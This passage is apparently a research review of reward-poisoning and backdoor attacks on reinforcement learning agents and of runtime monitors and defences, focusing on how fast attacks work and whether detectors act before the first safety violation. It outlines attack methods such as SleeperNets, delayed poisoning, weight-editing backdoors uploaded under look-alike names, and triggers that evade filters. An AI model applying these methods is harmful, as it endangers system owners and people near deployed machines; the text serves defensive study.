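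That condition on k is restrictive, because with two actions and q = 0.1 each additional target state multiplies the second term by 20. The adaptive attacks did better than this when run on chains of 3 to 12 states. The training they needed grew only in proportion to the number of states, while the training needed by the best non-adaptive attack grew exponentially.

The abstract goes further and says that non-adaptive attacks require exponentially many steps. But the general proof gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't rule out a faster non-adaptive attack on some other task. The chain calculation and the experiments are the evidence that such attacks can be that slow.

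The adaptive attack is fast only when it can change rewards by a large amount. In the five-state chain, where it took 30.4 steps on average, the limit was 1. The non-adaptive attack's 9,430 steps came from a test with a limit of 0.2, so the two numbers aren't a fair comparison. A separate experiment gave both kinds of attack the same limits. The best adaptive attack needed only 13 steps with a limit of 1, but with a limit of 0.1 it was no better than a non-adaptive one. Non-adaptive attacks gained little from a higher limit.

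These results rest on the strong assumptions that the task has finitely many states and actions and that the attacker knows both the task and the learner's current table. The two thresholds also assume that the learner's adjustments shrink as training goes on. They didn't shrink in the chain experiments, so those experiments illustrate the thresholds but don't strictly test them. Zhang and colleagues also attacked one neural network, which had already learned to balance the pole in CartPole. An attack they trained for the purpose ruined its performance much faster than subtracting 1.1 from every reward did.

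### Learning quickly and failing slowly

A policy may learn bad behaviour after little training but take a long time to show it. In the chain, which is an extreme case, an adaptive attack can teach the full target policy in 13 steps, but that policy misbehaves only in state 1. If the owner deploys it from the usual start with exploration off, it moves right, reaches the goal in one step and never goes near the wall. If exploration stays on, it first hits the wall after more than 8,000 steps on average.

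Backdoors have the same problem when the attacker's criterion is that the agent takes a target action, because that action may be easy to learn but mostly harmless. When Rathbun and colleagues tested SleeperNets on Bitcoin trading, the target action was a full bet against the currency. They point out that the agent can reverse the trade the next day, so it risks only one day's price change. Learning to steer towards a distant hazard whenever the trigger appears would probably take more training, because the agent has to get many steps right, but this behaviour could cause a violation much sooner.

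An experiment could compare training time with time to failure by saving copies of the policy throughout training and measuring how long each takes to fail. Jiang and colleagues report time to failure only for finished policies, so their results don't show when in training the backdoor first worked.

### Tasks that are expensive to poison

The effort an attack takes also depends on the task. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a test that separates tasks that take little effort to attack from those that take a lot, for linear Markov decision processes. In these tasks, a list of numbers called features describes each action in each state, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. The chances of moving to each next state depend on the features in a similar way.

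They measure an attack by the total change it makes to rewards over N training episodes. A task is attackable if the attacker can make the learner follow the target policy in nearly all episodes while this total grows more slowly than N, so that the average change per episode falls towards zero. Otherwise, the attacker has to keep changing rewards for as long as training lasts.

The test looks for new reward weights that leave the reward of every target action unchanged but make that action better than each alternative by a margin g:

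$$Q'(s,a^\dagger) \ge Q'(s,a) + g$$

Here a† is the target action in state s, a is any other action, and Q′ is the value under the new rewards. The condition must hold in every state the target policy visits, and the weights must stay below a certain size. A standard optimization program finds the largest possible g, and the task is attackable exactly when this value is above zero.

A positive margin means the attacker needs to change few rewards, because it changes a reward only when the learner departs from the target policy. These departures consistently bring low rewards, so the learner makes fewer and fewer of them.

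Shared features between actions can make the attack impossible. Suppose a task has one state and three actions, with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), and the attacker wants the agent to choose the third. For any weights, the third action's reward is the average of the other two, so it can never be higher than both. If every action had its own feature, the attacker could lower the other two rewards without changing the third. In that case, with a limit Δ on each reward change, the test gives the upper threshold of Zhang and colleagues, and g is positive exactly when Δ is above that threshold.

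For the remaining tasks, the guarantee doesn't cover every learner. A task counts as attackable only if the attack works against every learner whose mistakes become rare over time, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues needed just one such learner that resists the attack to prove that a task isn't attackable. They used a standard algorithm called LSVI-UCB. A different learner might still be easy to attack on the same task.

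An attacker who doesn't know the task has to estimate it first. In this case, under several further conditions, the attack cost has a proven bound that grows roughly as N to the power ¾, where N is the number of training episodes. Ten times as many episodes therefore raise the bound by a factor of about 5.6.

The researchers tested the prediction on three simulated control tasks: MountainCar, Half-Cheetah (a running robot) and Pendulum. The attacker wanted the car to climb the opposite hill, the robot to run backwards and the pendulum to stay at a right angle. None of these tasks is linear, so the researchers trained a neural network to produce features that make each task approximately linear. For each task, they collected 100 of these approximately linear versions that tested as vulnerable and 100 that tested as robust, and attacked each version for up to 20,000 episodes.

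| Task | Attack succeeded, predicted vulnerable | Attack failed, predicted robust |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The total reward change followed a similar pattern. It levelled off in all the vulnerable versions, which means the attacker had less and less to correct. It kept climbing in 92% to 95% of the robust versions.

The predictions are good, though 7% to 12% of attacks on versions predicted to be robust still reached their goal. It is less clear how well the predictions apply to the original tasks, because the test assesses the features the network happened to learn, and the same task could be rated vulnerable or robust depending on those features. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues warn that there may be no guarantee for the original environment, yet they conclude that the test accurately predicts attack success there.

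The point where the cost curve levels off could be used to measure how much training the attack needs, but they use only the curve's shape. For Half-Cheetah, they also plot the distance between the weights of the victim's network and those of a network that follows the target policy. This distance falls quickly towards zero in vulnerable versions. It's an indirect measure, because two networks with very different weights can behave identically.

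### Choosing which steps to poison

Some training steps influence the learner more than others. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, used this in an early attack on neural network policies. They set separate limits on how many policy updates the attacker could poison and how much it could change the data for each one. Their method estimates how strongly a given amount of tampering would disturb each update, then poisons the most vulnerable ones. The attacker doesn't need to know how the environment works, unlike in most earlier attacks with guarantees.

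Later backdoor attacks make similar choices, and SleeperNets shows how much these choices can reduce the training an attack needs. TrojDRL gives a fixed reward for the target action, which may be too little if another action leads to large rewards later. SleeperNets waits until the episode ends, when the attacker can see the later rewards. It then alters the observations and rewards of some steps so that the later rewards cancel out and the agent is rewarded only for the target action.

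Rathbun and colleagues tested how much tampering this requires in Highway Merge, where a car has to make room for a vehicle entering the road. SleeperNets had a success rate of 1% when it poisoned 0.1% of training steps, 95% at 0.25% and 100% at 0.5%. A version of TrojDRL that can't change the agent's actions needed 2.5% to get above 90%, and the agent's normal return then fell by 11%. (These TrojDRL figures follow the main text. The appendix table appears to have swapped the rows of TrojDRL and another attack.)

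Larger reward changes can partly make up for poisoning fewer steps. With 0.5% of steps poisoned, increasing the size of the reward for the target action from 10 to 40 raised SleeperNets' success rate from 84% to 100% and TrojDRL's from 4% to 57%. A comparison at equal poisoning ratios can therefore favour whichever attack changes the rewards more.

An attack can also fail because it poisons too selectively. BadRL, another attack in the comparison, poisons only the moments when the target action would do the most damage. Highway Merge has few such moments, and the attack's final success rate there was 0.2%.

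SleeperNets is one of the few backdoor attacks with published learning curves. In Highway Merge and in a car navigation task, its success rate rose to nearly 100% early in training, while the other two attacks levelled off below 60% and 90%. Rathbun and colleagues describe the rise as quick but don't say how many steps it took.

Their poisoning ratios allow a rough estimate for two other tasks, because the attacker stopped tampering whenever the success rate was 100%. In Breakout, the attack had a budget of 0.03% of steps but used only 0.001%. If the 0.001% is a share of the whole training run, the attacker was active for about a thirtieth of the run, and the backdoor worked perfectly for the rest. The same calculation for Bitcoin trading, with a budget of 0.005% and an actual ratio of 0.0006%, gives about 12% of training.

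One of the main claims of the ICML 2026 paper *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* is that its attack, SpecDRL, "accelerates backdoor convergence". SpecDRL hides the trigger in parts of the observation to which the agent is least sensitive. It selects the steps to poison based on how much reward is still to come and how far off the agent's predictions were. Its success rate was nearly 100% across 12 Atari games. The abstract doesn't quantify the speed-up or specify whether it refers to all training steps or only to poisoned ones, and the difference could be large for an attack that selects its steps so carefully.

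Other work mainly reports final success rates. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, addressed a weakness of SleeperNets, whose reward changes can become arbitrarily large and therefore conspicuous. Their inception attacks keep every reward within the task's normal range, and they proved that these attacks can still succeed. The attacks reached a 100% success rate in several environments, but that figure doesn't show how the restriction affects speed. Smaller reward changes probably require more poisoned steps, as they did for SleeperNets.

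### When to start poisoning

*TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that poisoning from the first training step is usually a mistake, even for an attacker who wants the backdoor as soon as possible. In a test on a simulated hopping robot, poisoning from the start made the attack's success rate rise rapidly, but the robot never learned to hop. Its normal performance stayed near zero throughout training, so the owner would have discarded it.

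They then delayed the attack by 0% to 50% of the training run in four tasks. Attack success rose fastest when the attack started immediately, but normal performance was consistently poor. In most of the tasks, attack success and normal performance both came close to their best values only when the attacker waited for at least 40% to 50% of training.

TooBadRL chooses the delay automatically. It tests the agent at regular intervals and compares its latest scores with the ones before them. When a statistical test no longer finds a significant difference, the attack begins. (Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that learning has finished. With only a few noisy scores to compare, the test could miss a real improvement and start the attack too early.)

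If an attack starts partway through training, the amount of training it needs depends on where the count begins, as with time to failure. Suppose the attack starts at step 5 million and the backdoor works at step 5.2 million. The count is 5.2 million steps from the start of training, or 200,000 from the start of the attack. The first figure measures how long the agent trained without a working backdoor. The second measures how fast the attack works on an agent that already knows its task, which may differ from how fast it would work on one that has just started learning.

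Li and colleagues report only the results at the end of training for most of their comparisons. In the hopping task, TooBadRL had a success rate of 98% against agents trained with PPO and 59% against agents trained with A2C, an older algorithm. The A2C agents may have resisted the backdoor, or they may have been learning more slowly. Their normal performance was much lower, at 65% of the reference range compared with 94%, so slow learning is at least plausible. Measuring the success rate at regular intervals would show whether it was still rising when training stopped.

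### Backdoors without poisoned training

Some attacks need no training. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) describes InfrectroRL, which plants a backdoor in an already trained policy by editing its neural network's weights. The attacker needs access to the network but not to its training data.

The attack modifies one neuron in each layer so that together they act as a switch. The first neuron is changed to respond differently when the trigger is in the observation. The modified neurons in later layers pass this signal on, making the network choose the target action. The attacker also adjusts the trigger so that it activates the switch reliably. This takes minutes on a graphics processor, compared with hours or days for attacks that train a network. The attacker could then upload the altered policy to a public repository under a name similar to the original's.

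Vyas and colleagues found that the attack rivalled the best training-time backdoors in six Atari games. The victim's training was entirely clean, so an agent can have a working backdoor even when the poisoning ratio is zero. That ratio also doesn't measure how soon the agent fails when the trigger appears.

Their second attack, TrojanentRL, poisons the training data, although its use of a software component makes it easy to confuse with the previous case. The attacker alters the rollout buffer, which stores the agent's recent experience, and the developer unknowingly installs the altered version. It then tampers with observations and rewards while the agent trains, without any change to the developer's own code. The training this attack needs is therefore counted as usual. The count restarts whenever the developer trains a new policy with the same component, which matters for defences that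 rely on retraining.

An attack on a finished policy can also require training. In *TrojanTO*, Dai et al. (2026) planted backdoors in models that had already learned to control an agent from recorded behaviour by training them further, with poisoned data amounting to 0.3% of the recorded episodes. Only this further training counts towards the attack's training time. Someone who downloads the finished model can't see how much of either kind of training it had, and has no chance to notice the backdoor until the agent is running.

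## Detecting an attack before the first violation

A defence that acts while the agent is running has to finish its work before the first violation. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm D steps after an attack begins, and the response, such as braking or switching to a backup controller, takes another R steps. The defence prevents the violation if

$$D + R < \tau$$

where τ is the first-violation time, counted from the start of the attack. If the monitor misses the attack altogether, D is infinite. All three quantities vary from one attack to the next, so the figure to report is P(D + R < τ), the share of attacks that the defence stops in time.

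### Why averages mislead

The mean time to failure doesn't determine the share of violations that a detector stops in time. When the detection delay D and the response time R are constant, that share is S(D + R), the height of the survival curve at step D + R. For example, if half of the violations come at step 20 and half at step 180, the mean is 100 steps, but a detector with a 50-step delay and an instant response prevents only half of them.

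The average detection delay can mislead in the same way. Suppose the delay is 10 steps for half of the attacks and 100 for the rest. If the shorter delays occur on the fast attacks, the detector stops all of the attacks. If they occur on the slow attacks, it stops only half, and if delay and attack speed are unrelated, it stops 75%. A tester therefore has to record D and τ in the same episodes. The tester must also turn the response off, because a successful response would prevent the violation being timed.

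Including episodes that would have been safe anyway can inflate the result. In the earlier example, a detector with a 50-step delay is too slow for every violation that attack A causes, but it would still count as detecting the attack before τ in the 70% of episodes without a violation. The share should cover only episodes that end in a violation when nobody intervenes.

Counting all of R is slightly cautious for a robot that has to brake, because a robot that slows down evenly over R steps covers half the distance it would have covered at full speed. If it was approaching the hazard at constant speed, it stops in time whenever D + R/2 is less than τ.

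### Deadlines from a machine's dynamics

The value of τ is unknown during an attack, but control engineers can calculate a lower limit for it. *Adaptive Window-Based Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calculates this limit, which it calls the detection deadline, for computer-controlled machines whose sensor readings an attacker falsifies.

The method needs a linear model of the machine:

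$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + v_t$$

Here x is the machine's state, u is the control input and v is noise of limited size, while A and B describe how the machine responds. Starting from a trusted past state, the method calculates every state the machine could reach after one step, two steps and so on, using any input its motors allow. The deadline is the last step before this set of states touches the unsafe region. For the robot in the earlier example, which needs at least 75 steps to reach the nearest hazard, the deadline is 74 steps. The method overestimates the set slightly by design, so the true deadline may be later.

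The detector predicts each sensor reading from the previous one and averages the prediction errors over a window of recent steps. It raises an alarm when the average exceeds a threshold. For attacks that the detector can catch, the length of the window limits the delay, so Zhang and colleagues keep the window equal to the current deadline. The window shortens as the system gets closer to danger, which makes the detector react faster but average out less of the noise.

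They compared the adaptive window with a fixed one on five simulated machines and three kinds of sensor attack, with 100 runs for each of the 15 combinations. Across all 1,500 runs, the fixed window missed the deadline in 1,132 and the adaptive one in 96. However, the adaptive window raised too many false alarms in 478 runs, compared with 224 for the fixed one.

Of the 96 misses, 76 came from one combination, a turning vehicle whose sensor readings arrived late. Zhang and colleagues attribute misses to some attacks hardly affecting the machine. That is plausible, because the deadline assumes the worst possible inputs, so a machine can miss it without becoming unsafe. But Zhang and colleagues count missed deadlines rather than violations, so their results don't give P(D + R < τ).

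A long window can also miss a short attack completely. In a test with a simulated aircraft, windows of up to 35 steps caught a 15-step attack in all 100 runs, but a 40-step window missed it in three because the average then mixed 15 false readings with 25 normal ones.

Another test used a model car driving at 4 m/s, with a safe range of 2 to 10 m/s. The attack added 2.5 m/s to the speed reading, so a controller that used the false reading would slow the car to about 1.5 m/s. The adaptive detector raised an alarm on the first step of the attack. A detector with a fixed window of 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds, raised an alarm only after the car had left the safe range.

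### Leaving time to respond

An alarm exactly at the deadline leaves no time for a response. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had studied the response two years earlier in *Real-Time Attack-Recovery for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Linear Approximations*. When the alarm sounds, their system stops relying on the sensors. It works out the machine's current state from the last state recorded before the attack and the known control inputs. It then calculates how many steps remain before the machine could become unsafe, and looks for a sequence of inputs that brings it back to normal within that time.

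They assumed a detector was already in place and chose the detection times themselves. The table converts those times to control steps and shows how many steps were left for recovery.

| Simulated system | Assumed detection delay | Steps left for recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Turning vehicle | 80 | 3–5 |
| Electrical circuit | 65 | 8–18 |
| Motor position | 40 | 11–20 |
| Aircraft pitch | 73 | 17–21 |
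| Quadrotor | 55 | 14–20 |

The vehicle makes 50 decisions per second, so it had at most a tenth of a second to recover, far too little time for a human operator to react. The computer planned each recovery in 0.7 to 11 milliseconds, at most 55% of one control step, and all 15 recoveries succeeded. But recovery fails if the vehicle is already at the edge of the unsafe region when the alarm sounds, because the deadline is then zero.

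*Recovery-Guaranteed Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Xu, Chen and colleagues, presents a later system that plans detection and recovery together. At every step, the system checks whether a safe recovery would still be possible over the next few steps (three in the experiments). It lowers the detector's alarm threshold if recovery might soon become impossible, and raises it to avoid false alarms if there is time to spare.

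They tested it on a group of vehicles driving in formation, a lane-keeping car and an aircraft, with three attacks on each. In 100 runs of each combination, their detector always preserved the three-step margin. A fixed window failed in 59 to 95 runs, and CUSUM, a standard detector that adds up errors over time, failed in 37 to 77. Their detector also had the lowest false positive rate in all but two of the nine combinations, both of them attacks on the aircraft.

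An experiment with a small four-wheeled vehicle shows why the condition should include the response time. The vehicle followed a circular track while an attacker falsified its motion sensor. With the fixed window, the alarm sounded while the vehicle was still on the track, but too late for it to steer back, and it hit an obstacle. A test that only checked whether the alarm came before the violation would have counted this as a success. With the new detector, the alarm came earlier and the vehicle recovered.

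The margin causes more false alarms when the task is harder. In the formation-driving task, the false positive rate was zero with little noise and a wide target range for the distance between vehicles. With four times the noise and a range half as wide, it was 53.1%. Even the lowest rate in the main comparison, 1.2%, could be a nuisance. If it means 1.2% of steps, a controller making 25 decisions per second would raise a false alarm about every three seconds.

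### Waiting for a second opinion

Waiting for several warnings in a row reduces false alarms. *BehaviorGuard* does this for backdoored agents. At each step, it measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from their averages in clean runs. It flags a step if the difference is larger than in 95% of clean steps, and intervenes only after L flags in a row. The delay is therefore at least L steps if the flags begin with the attack.

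The table shows the trade-off under the simplifying assumptions that the detector flags 80% of attacked steps and 5% of normal ones, and that each flag is independent of the others.

| Flags required (L) | Average delay in steps | Average steps between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 20 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 420 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 8,420 |
| 5 | 10.3 | 3.4 million |
| 10 | 41.6 | over 10 trillion |

Requiring three flags instead of one adds little delay and removes nearly all the false alarms. Requiring ten would take longer than the poisoned Breakout agents took to lose a life. Real flags are not independent, because an agent in an unusual but harmless situation usually stays there for several steps. False alarms would therefore be much more common than in the table, and the owner would have to choose L by testing.

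### Watching the policy's neurons

A monitor with access to the policy's neural network can look there for a trigger's effect. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) is about detecting triggers that look like a normal part of the environment, such as a missing tile in Breakout's wall of bricks. An existing defence that filters the agent's observations had removed TrojDRL's white patch, but had no effect on the missing tile.

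They built their detector for a grid world in which the agent must go through a gap in a wall of lava. Extra lava squares appear in every episode, and when they form a cross with the wall, they trigger the backdoored agent to walk into the lava. Without the trigger, it performed as well as a clean agent, with about 95% accuracy over 1,000 episodes.

The detector learns from clean episodes only, since the defender doesn't know the trigger. Vyas and colleagues recorded the activity of 64 neurons over 10,000 such episodes and noted each neuron's normal range, for example from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. The detector counts how often neurons' activity falls outside these ranges and flags an episode if the count exceeds a threshold. The best version flagged 92% of the episodes with a trigger and 3% of those without.

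A 3% false positive rate is a problem if attacks are rare. If one episode in 1,000 contains the trigger, only about 3% of the flagged episodes are real attacks. If the owner handed control to a human after every alarm, nearly all of the handovers would be unnecessary.

Vyas and colleagues present their method as runtime detection but did not measure detection delay. The 92% refers to whole episodes, so it doesn't show whether the alarm would come before the agent reached the lava. It is only an upper limit on the share of attacks stopped in time. They tried thresholds of up to 80 unusual activations, and the highest would take at least two steps to reach because 64 neurons can produce at most 64 in one step. The agent may have seen the trigger for only about three steps per episode, which would leave few steps for detection. This estimate comes from the 3,219 samples of neuron activity they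 collected from 1,000 episodes with the trigger, and it assumes that each sample is one step with the trigger in view.

In the doctoral thesis *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vyas (2025) develops the detector into a tool called Neural Watchdog and repeats the same accuracy figures. Vyas lists detection latency among the measures researchers may need when testing such defences in computer networks, and notes that nobody has yet tried the detector in realistic network defence or other safety-critical settings.

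### Judging single steps

Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, come closer to measuring early detection. They point out that SHINE, an earlier defence, must see a complete episode before it can identify the attacked steps, which is too late to stop the attack in that episode. PolicyGuard scores each step as it happens and needs only the agent's observations and actions, not its neural network.

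The score comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates how uncertain its own predictions are. PolicyGuard trains it on clean episodes, so its uncertainty rises when the agent does something unfamiliar. The model needs a complete episode as input, but during an attack the later steps haven't happened yet. PolicyGuard therefore inserts the steps so far into recorded clean episodes and uses the rest of each recording in place of the missing steps.

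Guo and Huang tested the method on the first four steps after the trigger took effect. Across seven games, a triggered step scored higher than a normal one about 86% of the time, both for triggers in the observation and for triggers formed by an opponent's moves. This figure, the AUROC, doesn't depend on an alarm threshold, so it can't be converted directly into a detection delay.

If the scores for normal and triggered steps followed bell curves with the same spread, a threshold that flagged 1% of normal steps would catch about 20% of triggered ones. Over four independent triggered steps, the chance of at least one alarm would be about 60%. The true figure is probably lower, because a step that looks normal is likely to be followed by another. To find P(D + R < τ), Guo and Huang would have to fix a threshold and record when the first alarm and first violation occurred in each episode.

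### Attacks that leave no trace in the sensors

The detectors from control engineering flag readings that don't fit the machine's physics. An attacker has to falsify a reading to trigger an active backdoor, and a model of the robot's motion could show that the reading is impossible.

Jiang and colleagues argue that comparing predicted and observed states can't reveal their weak passive backdoor attack, even during training, because the attack changes only the rewards and not how the robot moves in response to its actions. The same reasoning applies to the strong passive attack once the policy is in use. The attacker tampered with the robot's actions during training, but afterwards the sensors are accurate and the robot carries out the actions that the policy chooses, so the prediction error stays small even as the robot enters the hazard.

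The detection deadline is still valid in this case because it accounts for every input the motors can produce, including those a poisoned policy would choose. An owner could therefore calculate the deadline as Zhang and colleagues do, but would need a different detector to meet it.

Jiang and colleagues suggest checking during training whether the rewards fit the sensor data. This could expose a reward for driving into a hazard, but only someone who can observe the training can do this check. For a finished policy, the remaining options are to watch its actions or its neurons.

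Detecting an attack from the agent's actions is hardest near a hazard. BehaviorGuard compares the policy's action probabilities with an average over all clean situations. A sharp turn away from a hazard may be as far from that average as a sharp turn towards it, so the monitor could fail to distinguish safe driving from an attack. A detector that also used information about the robot's surroundings might do better.

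### Backdoors that fire beside a hazard

A passive backdoor that fires near a hazard also leaves little time for any of these methods. With the 0.3-unit trigger distance that Jiang and colleagues used, a robot moving 0.02 units per step could reach the hazard in 15 steps, so D + R would have to be less than 15. A detector with a 50-step delay would be fast enough only if the backdoor became active at least one unit from the hazard.

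An active attacker would have to watch the robot to time the false reading equally well, whereas a passive attacker gets this timing automatically.

Besides using a faster detector, the owner can make τ longer. If a separate controller limited the robot to 0.005 units per step within 0.3 units of a hazard, a collision would take at least 60 steps instead of 15. The robot would finish its task more slowly, but the limit would work even if the owner didn't know the trigger, as long as the attacker couldn't falsify the distance reading.

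## Comparing defences by timing and violation rate

A speed limit near hazards makes a poisoned robot fail later but leaves its backdoor in place. Most published defences try to remove the backdoor, hide the trigger from the policy or make the agent harder to poison. Researchers usually judge them by return, win rate or how often the trigger still works. A literature search found no defence study that reports the time to the first violation under poisoning, though one may exist.

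### Return with the trigger present

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence for people who download a policy and can't afford to train their own. The defence filters what the policy observes and leaves the policy unchanged.

The owner first runs the policy in a trigger-free environment and records its observations. A standard calculation then finds the directions in which these observations vary. In the Atari game Boxing, each observation was a list of 32 numbers from the game's memory, and the trigger changed one number, which stays at 0 in normal play, to 255. The defence kept only the 24 directions in which the recorded observations varied and treated them as the safe subspace. Projecting an observation onto this subspace reset that number to 0 before the policy saw it.

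The experiments used one backdoored policy in Boxing, where the trigger made the agent walk up to its opponent and take punches, and one in Breakout, where a patch on the screen made the paddle stop moving. The measure was average return over four trials of five episodes. With enough clean samples, the filtered policy scored as well with the trigger as the original policy did without it. Breakout needed far more samples than Boxing because the defence kept about 20,000 directions in Breakout, and n samples can reveal at most n directions.

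Bharti and colleagues write that the triggered Breakout agent loses lives "very quickly", but they don't measure how long it takes. Return partly reflects timing in Breakout, since a player who loses lives sooner has less time to score. In Boxing, the same low score could come from a few seconds of heavy losses or from steady losses throughout the match.

They also proved a limit on how much return the filtered policy can lose:

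$$V^* - V \;\le\; \frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\lambda_{d+1}+\dots+\lambda_D}\;+\;\varepsilon$$

Here V\* is the best expected discounted return without triggers, and V is the filtered policy's expected discounted return with triggers. L limits how sharply the policy's behaviour can change with its observations. The λ terms measure how much normal observations vary in the discarded directions, and ε is the error from limited samples.

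This guarantee implies one about timing if the reward is 1 for every safe step and 0 from the first violation onwards. Suppose the original policy never commits a violation without the trigger. If the loss of return is at most Δ, then

$$P(\tau \le t) \;\le\; \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\Delta}{\gamma^{t}}$$

With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 10, a tenth of the maximum return, at most 17% of episodes can have a violation within 50 steps, and at most 75% within 200 steps. The guarantee therefore protects much better against early violations than late ones.

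For Breakout, where each observation has 28,224 values, the guarantee needs about 28 billion samples when ε = 10 and γ = 0.99, assuming all other factors in the formula equal 1. The experiments used about 33,000, so the proof doesn't explain why the defence worked so well.

The proof also assumes that the whole trigger lies in the discarded directions. Vyas and colleagues evaded this defence by using a missing tile as the trigger. Tiles disappear in normal play, so the safe subspace has to include those changes, and the filter does not fully remove the trigger. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies the same kind of filter to agents that manage mobile phone networks, and reports 100% recovery in one setting with only 8 clean episodes. A trigger that resembled ordinary network traffic might evade it in the same way.

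### Win rate and trigger success

When the trigger is a series of moves by an opponent, the observation may contain nothing unusual to filter out. In *PolicyCleanse*, Guo, Li and colleagues instead search for the trigger by training an opponent that earns reward when the suspect agent does badly. The opponent moves for 10 steps in the humanoid games or 40 in the four-legged one, then stands still for 50 steps. If the suspect agent falls over or collects unusually little reward in that time, they count the moves as a likely trigger.

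Repeating the search from many random starting conditions correctly classified all 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents in each setting. The defence removed a backdoor by replacing the agent's bad responses to the trigger with better ones and retraining the agent on the corrected games and normal ones. The repaired agents won at least 3% more often than agents repaired by an earlier fine-tuning method.

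The 50-step wait is one of the few examples of a defence designed with timing in mind. Guo and colleagues found that the drop in reward was hard to see at first and became clear after about 40 steps. They detected fewer backdoors when they used shorter waits.

*Plan2Cleanse* reports "steps per trigger", which measures how much simulated play a defender needs to find a trigger, so a lower number is better. Its search needed 46 steps per trigger in the humanoid game, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. These figures don't measure how soon the agent fails once an attacker uses the trigger.

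Another common measure is the trigger success rate, the share of triggers that produce the planted response. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test fine-tuning as a defence against its supply-chain backdoor, SCAB. The attacker supplies a practice opponent that the victim trains against. Occasionally, the opponent does nothing for four steps as a trigger. If the victim then also does nothing for four steps, the opponent deliberately plays badly, which rewards the victim. The attacker never directly alters the victim's observations, rewards or network.

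The victim in the fine-tuning test played Surround, a game in which players lose by hitting walls. Before fine-tuning, 83.2% of triggers worked. The researchers then fine-tuned the victim against normal opponents, hoping it would unlearn its response to the triggers. The rate fell only to 78.5% after 64,000 steps and to 69.5% after 128,000.

Measured in triggers, fine-tuning barely delays the attack, assuming each trigger works independently of the others. It raises the average number of triggers needed to produce the first planted response from 1.20 to 1.44, and lowers the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in three tries from 99.5% to 97.2%.

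The victim's return gives a better impression of the defence. The table shows how much return the victim lost compared with games without triggers.

| Share of steps the attacker spends on triggers | Return lost before fine-tuning | Return lost after 128,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| 30% | 8.3 | 6.3 |

Fine-tuning removed about two thirds of the damage from rare triggers but only a quarter of the damage from frequent ones. (Liu and colleagues write that return still fell by 81.4% under the most frequent triggers after 64,000 steps, but the returns in their table, 9.5 and 1.3, give 86%.)

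Neither measure shows when the victim first crashed into a wall, which could be long after its first planted response.

### Regret under poisoned rewards

Some agents keep learning after deployment even though their networks no longer change. An in-context agent uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to choose its next action based on a record of its recent actions and rewards. An attacker can poison such an agent after training by falsifying the rewards in that record.

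Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, trained an agent called AT-DPT (AT for "adversarially trained") to withstand reward poisoning. They started with an existing in-context agent, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), and trained it on 200 tasks, each with its own attacker. The attackers learned to falsify rewards in ways that lowered the agent's true reward, while the agent learned to find the best action despite the falsified rewards.

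In the main test, the agent chose 500 times among five options with unknown average rewards, and the attacker could falsify 40% of the rewards the agent saw. The measure was regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best option. Thompson sampling is a standard method for this kind of problem, and crUCB is designed to resist false rewards.

| Agent | No attack | Attack trained against AT-DPT | Random false rewards |
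|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 13.0 | 24.2 | 38.7 |
| DPT | 11.5 | 63.6 | 37.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 106.3 | 34.2 |
| crUCB | 15.8 | 86.0 | 31.8 |

AT-DPT did far better than the alternatives against the trained attack, but performed slightly less well when nobody attacked. Random false rewards hurt it more than the attack designed for it did, and it did slightly worse than the alternatives against these random rewards. The agent seems to have learned how a clever attacker behaves, which is less useful against a random one.

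Regret adds up an agent's mistakes but doesn't show when they happened. An in-context agent starts with no data and has to try several options before it can know which is best, so it will make some early mistakes under any defence. If one of the five options were dangerous, adversarial training could cut regret by more than half without delaying the first dangerous choice.

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues) certifies policies instead of testing them against particular attacks. Its guarantees apply to agents that learn from recorded data when an attacker may have altered some of that data in any way. A certificate would be more useful for planning a response if it gave an upper limit on the number of violations by a given step.

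### Preventing violations, delaying them or removing the late ones

The missing timing data matter because defences can reduce harm in different ways. Suppose a tester runs a poisoned robot for 100 episodes of 500 steps each, with the trigger on. The first violation comes at step 20 in 30 episodes and at step 200 in another 30, and the other 40 have no violations.

A defence might prevent half of the violations regardless of when they would have happened. The violation rate falls from 60% to 30%, and the remaining violations still occur after 110 steps on average. The restricted mean, which counts safe episodes as 500 steps, rises from 266 to 383.

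Of the two other defences in the table, one delays every violation by 100 steps but prevents none. The other prevents all the late violations but none of the early ones, as a slow runtime monitor might.

| | Violation rate | Conditional mean | Restricted mean | Violations by step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60% | 110 | 266 | 30% |
| Delays every violation | 60% | 210 | 326 | 0% |
| Prevents late violations | 30% | 20 | 356 | 30% |

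Preventing the late violations makes the robot safer, but the conditional mean time to violation falls from 110 steps to 20 because only the early violations remain. Anyone who saw only that mean would conclude that the defence made the robot fail more than five times sooner.

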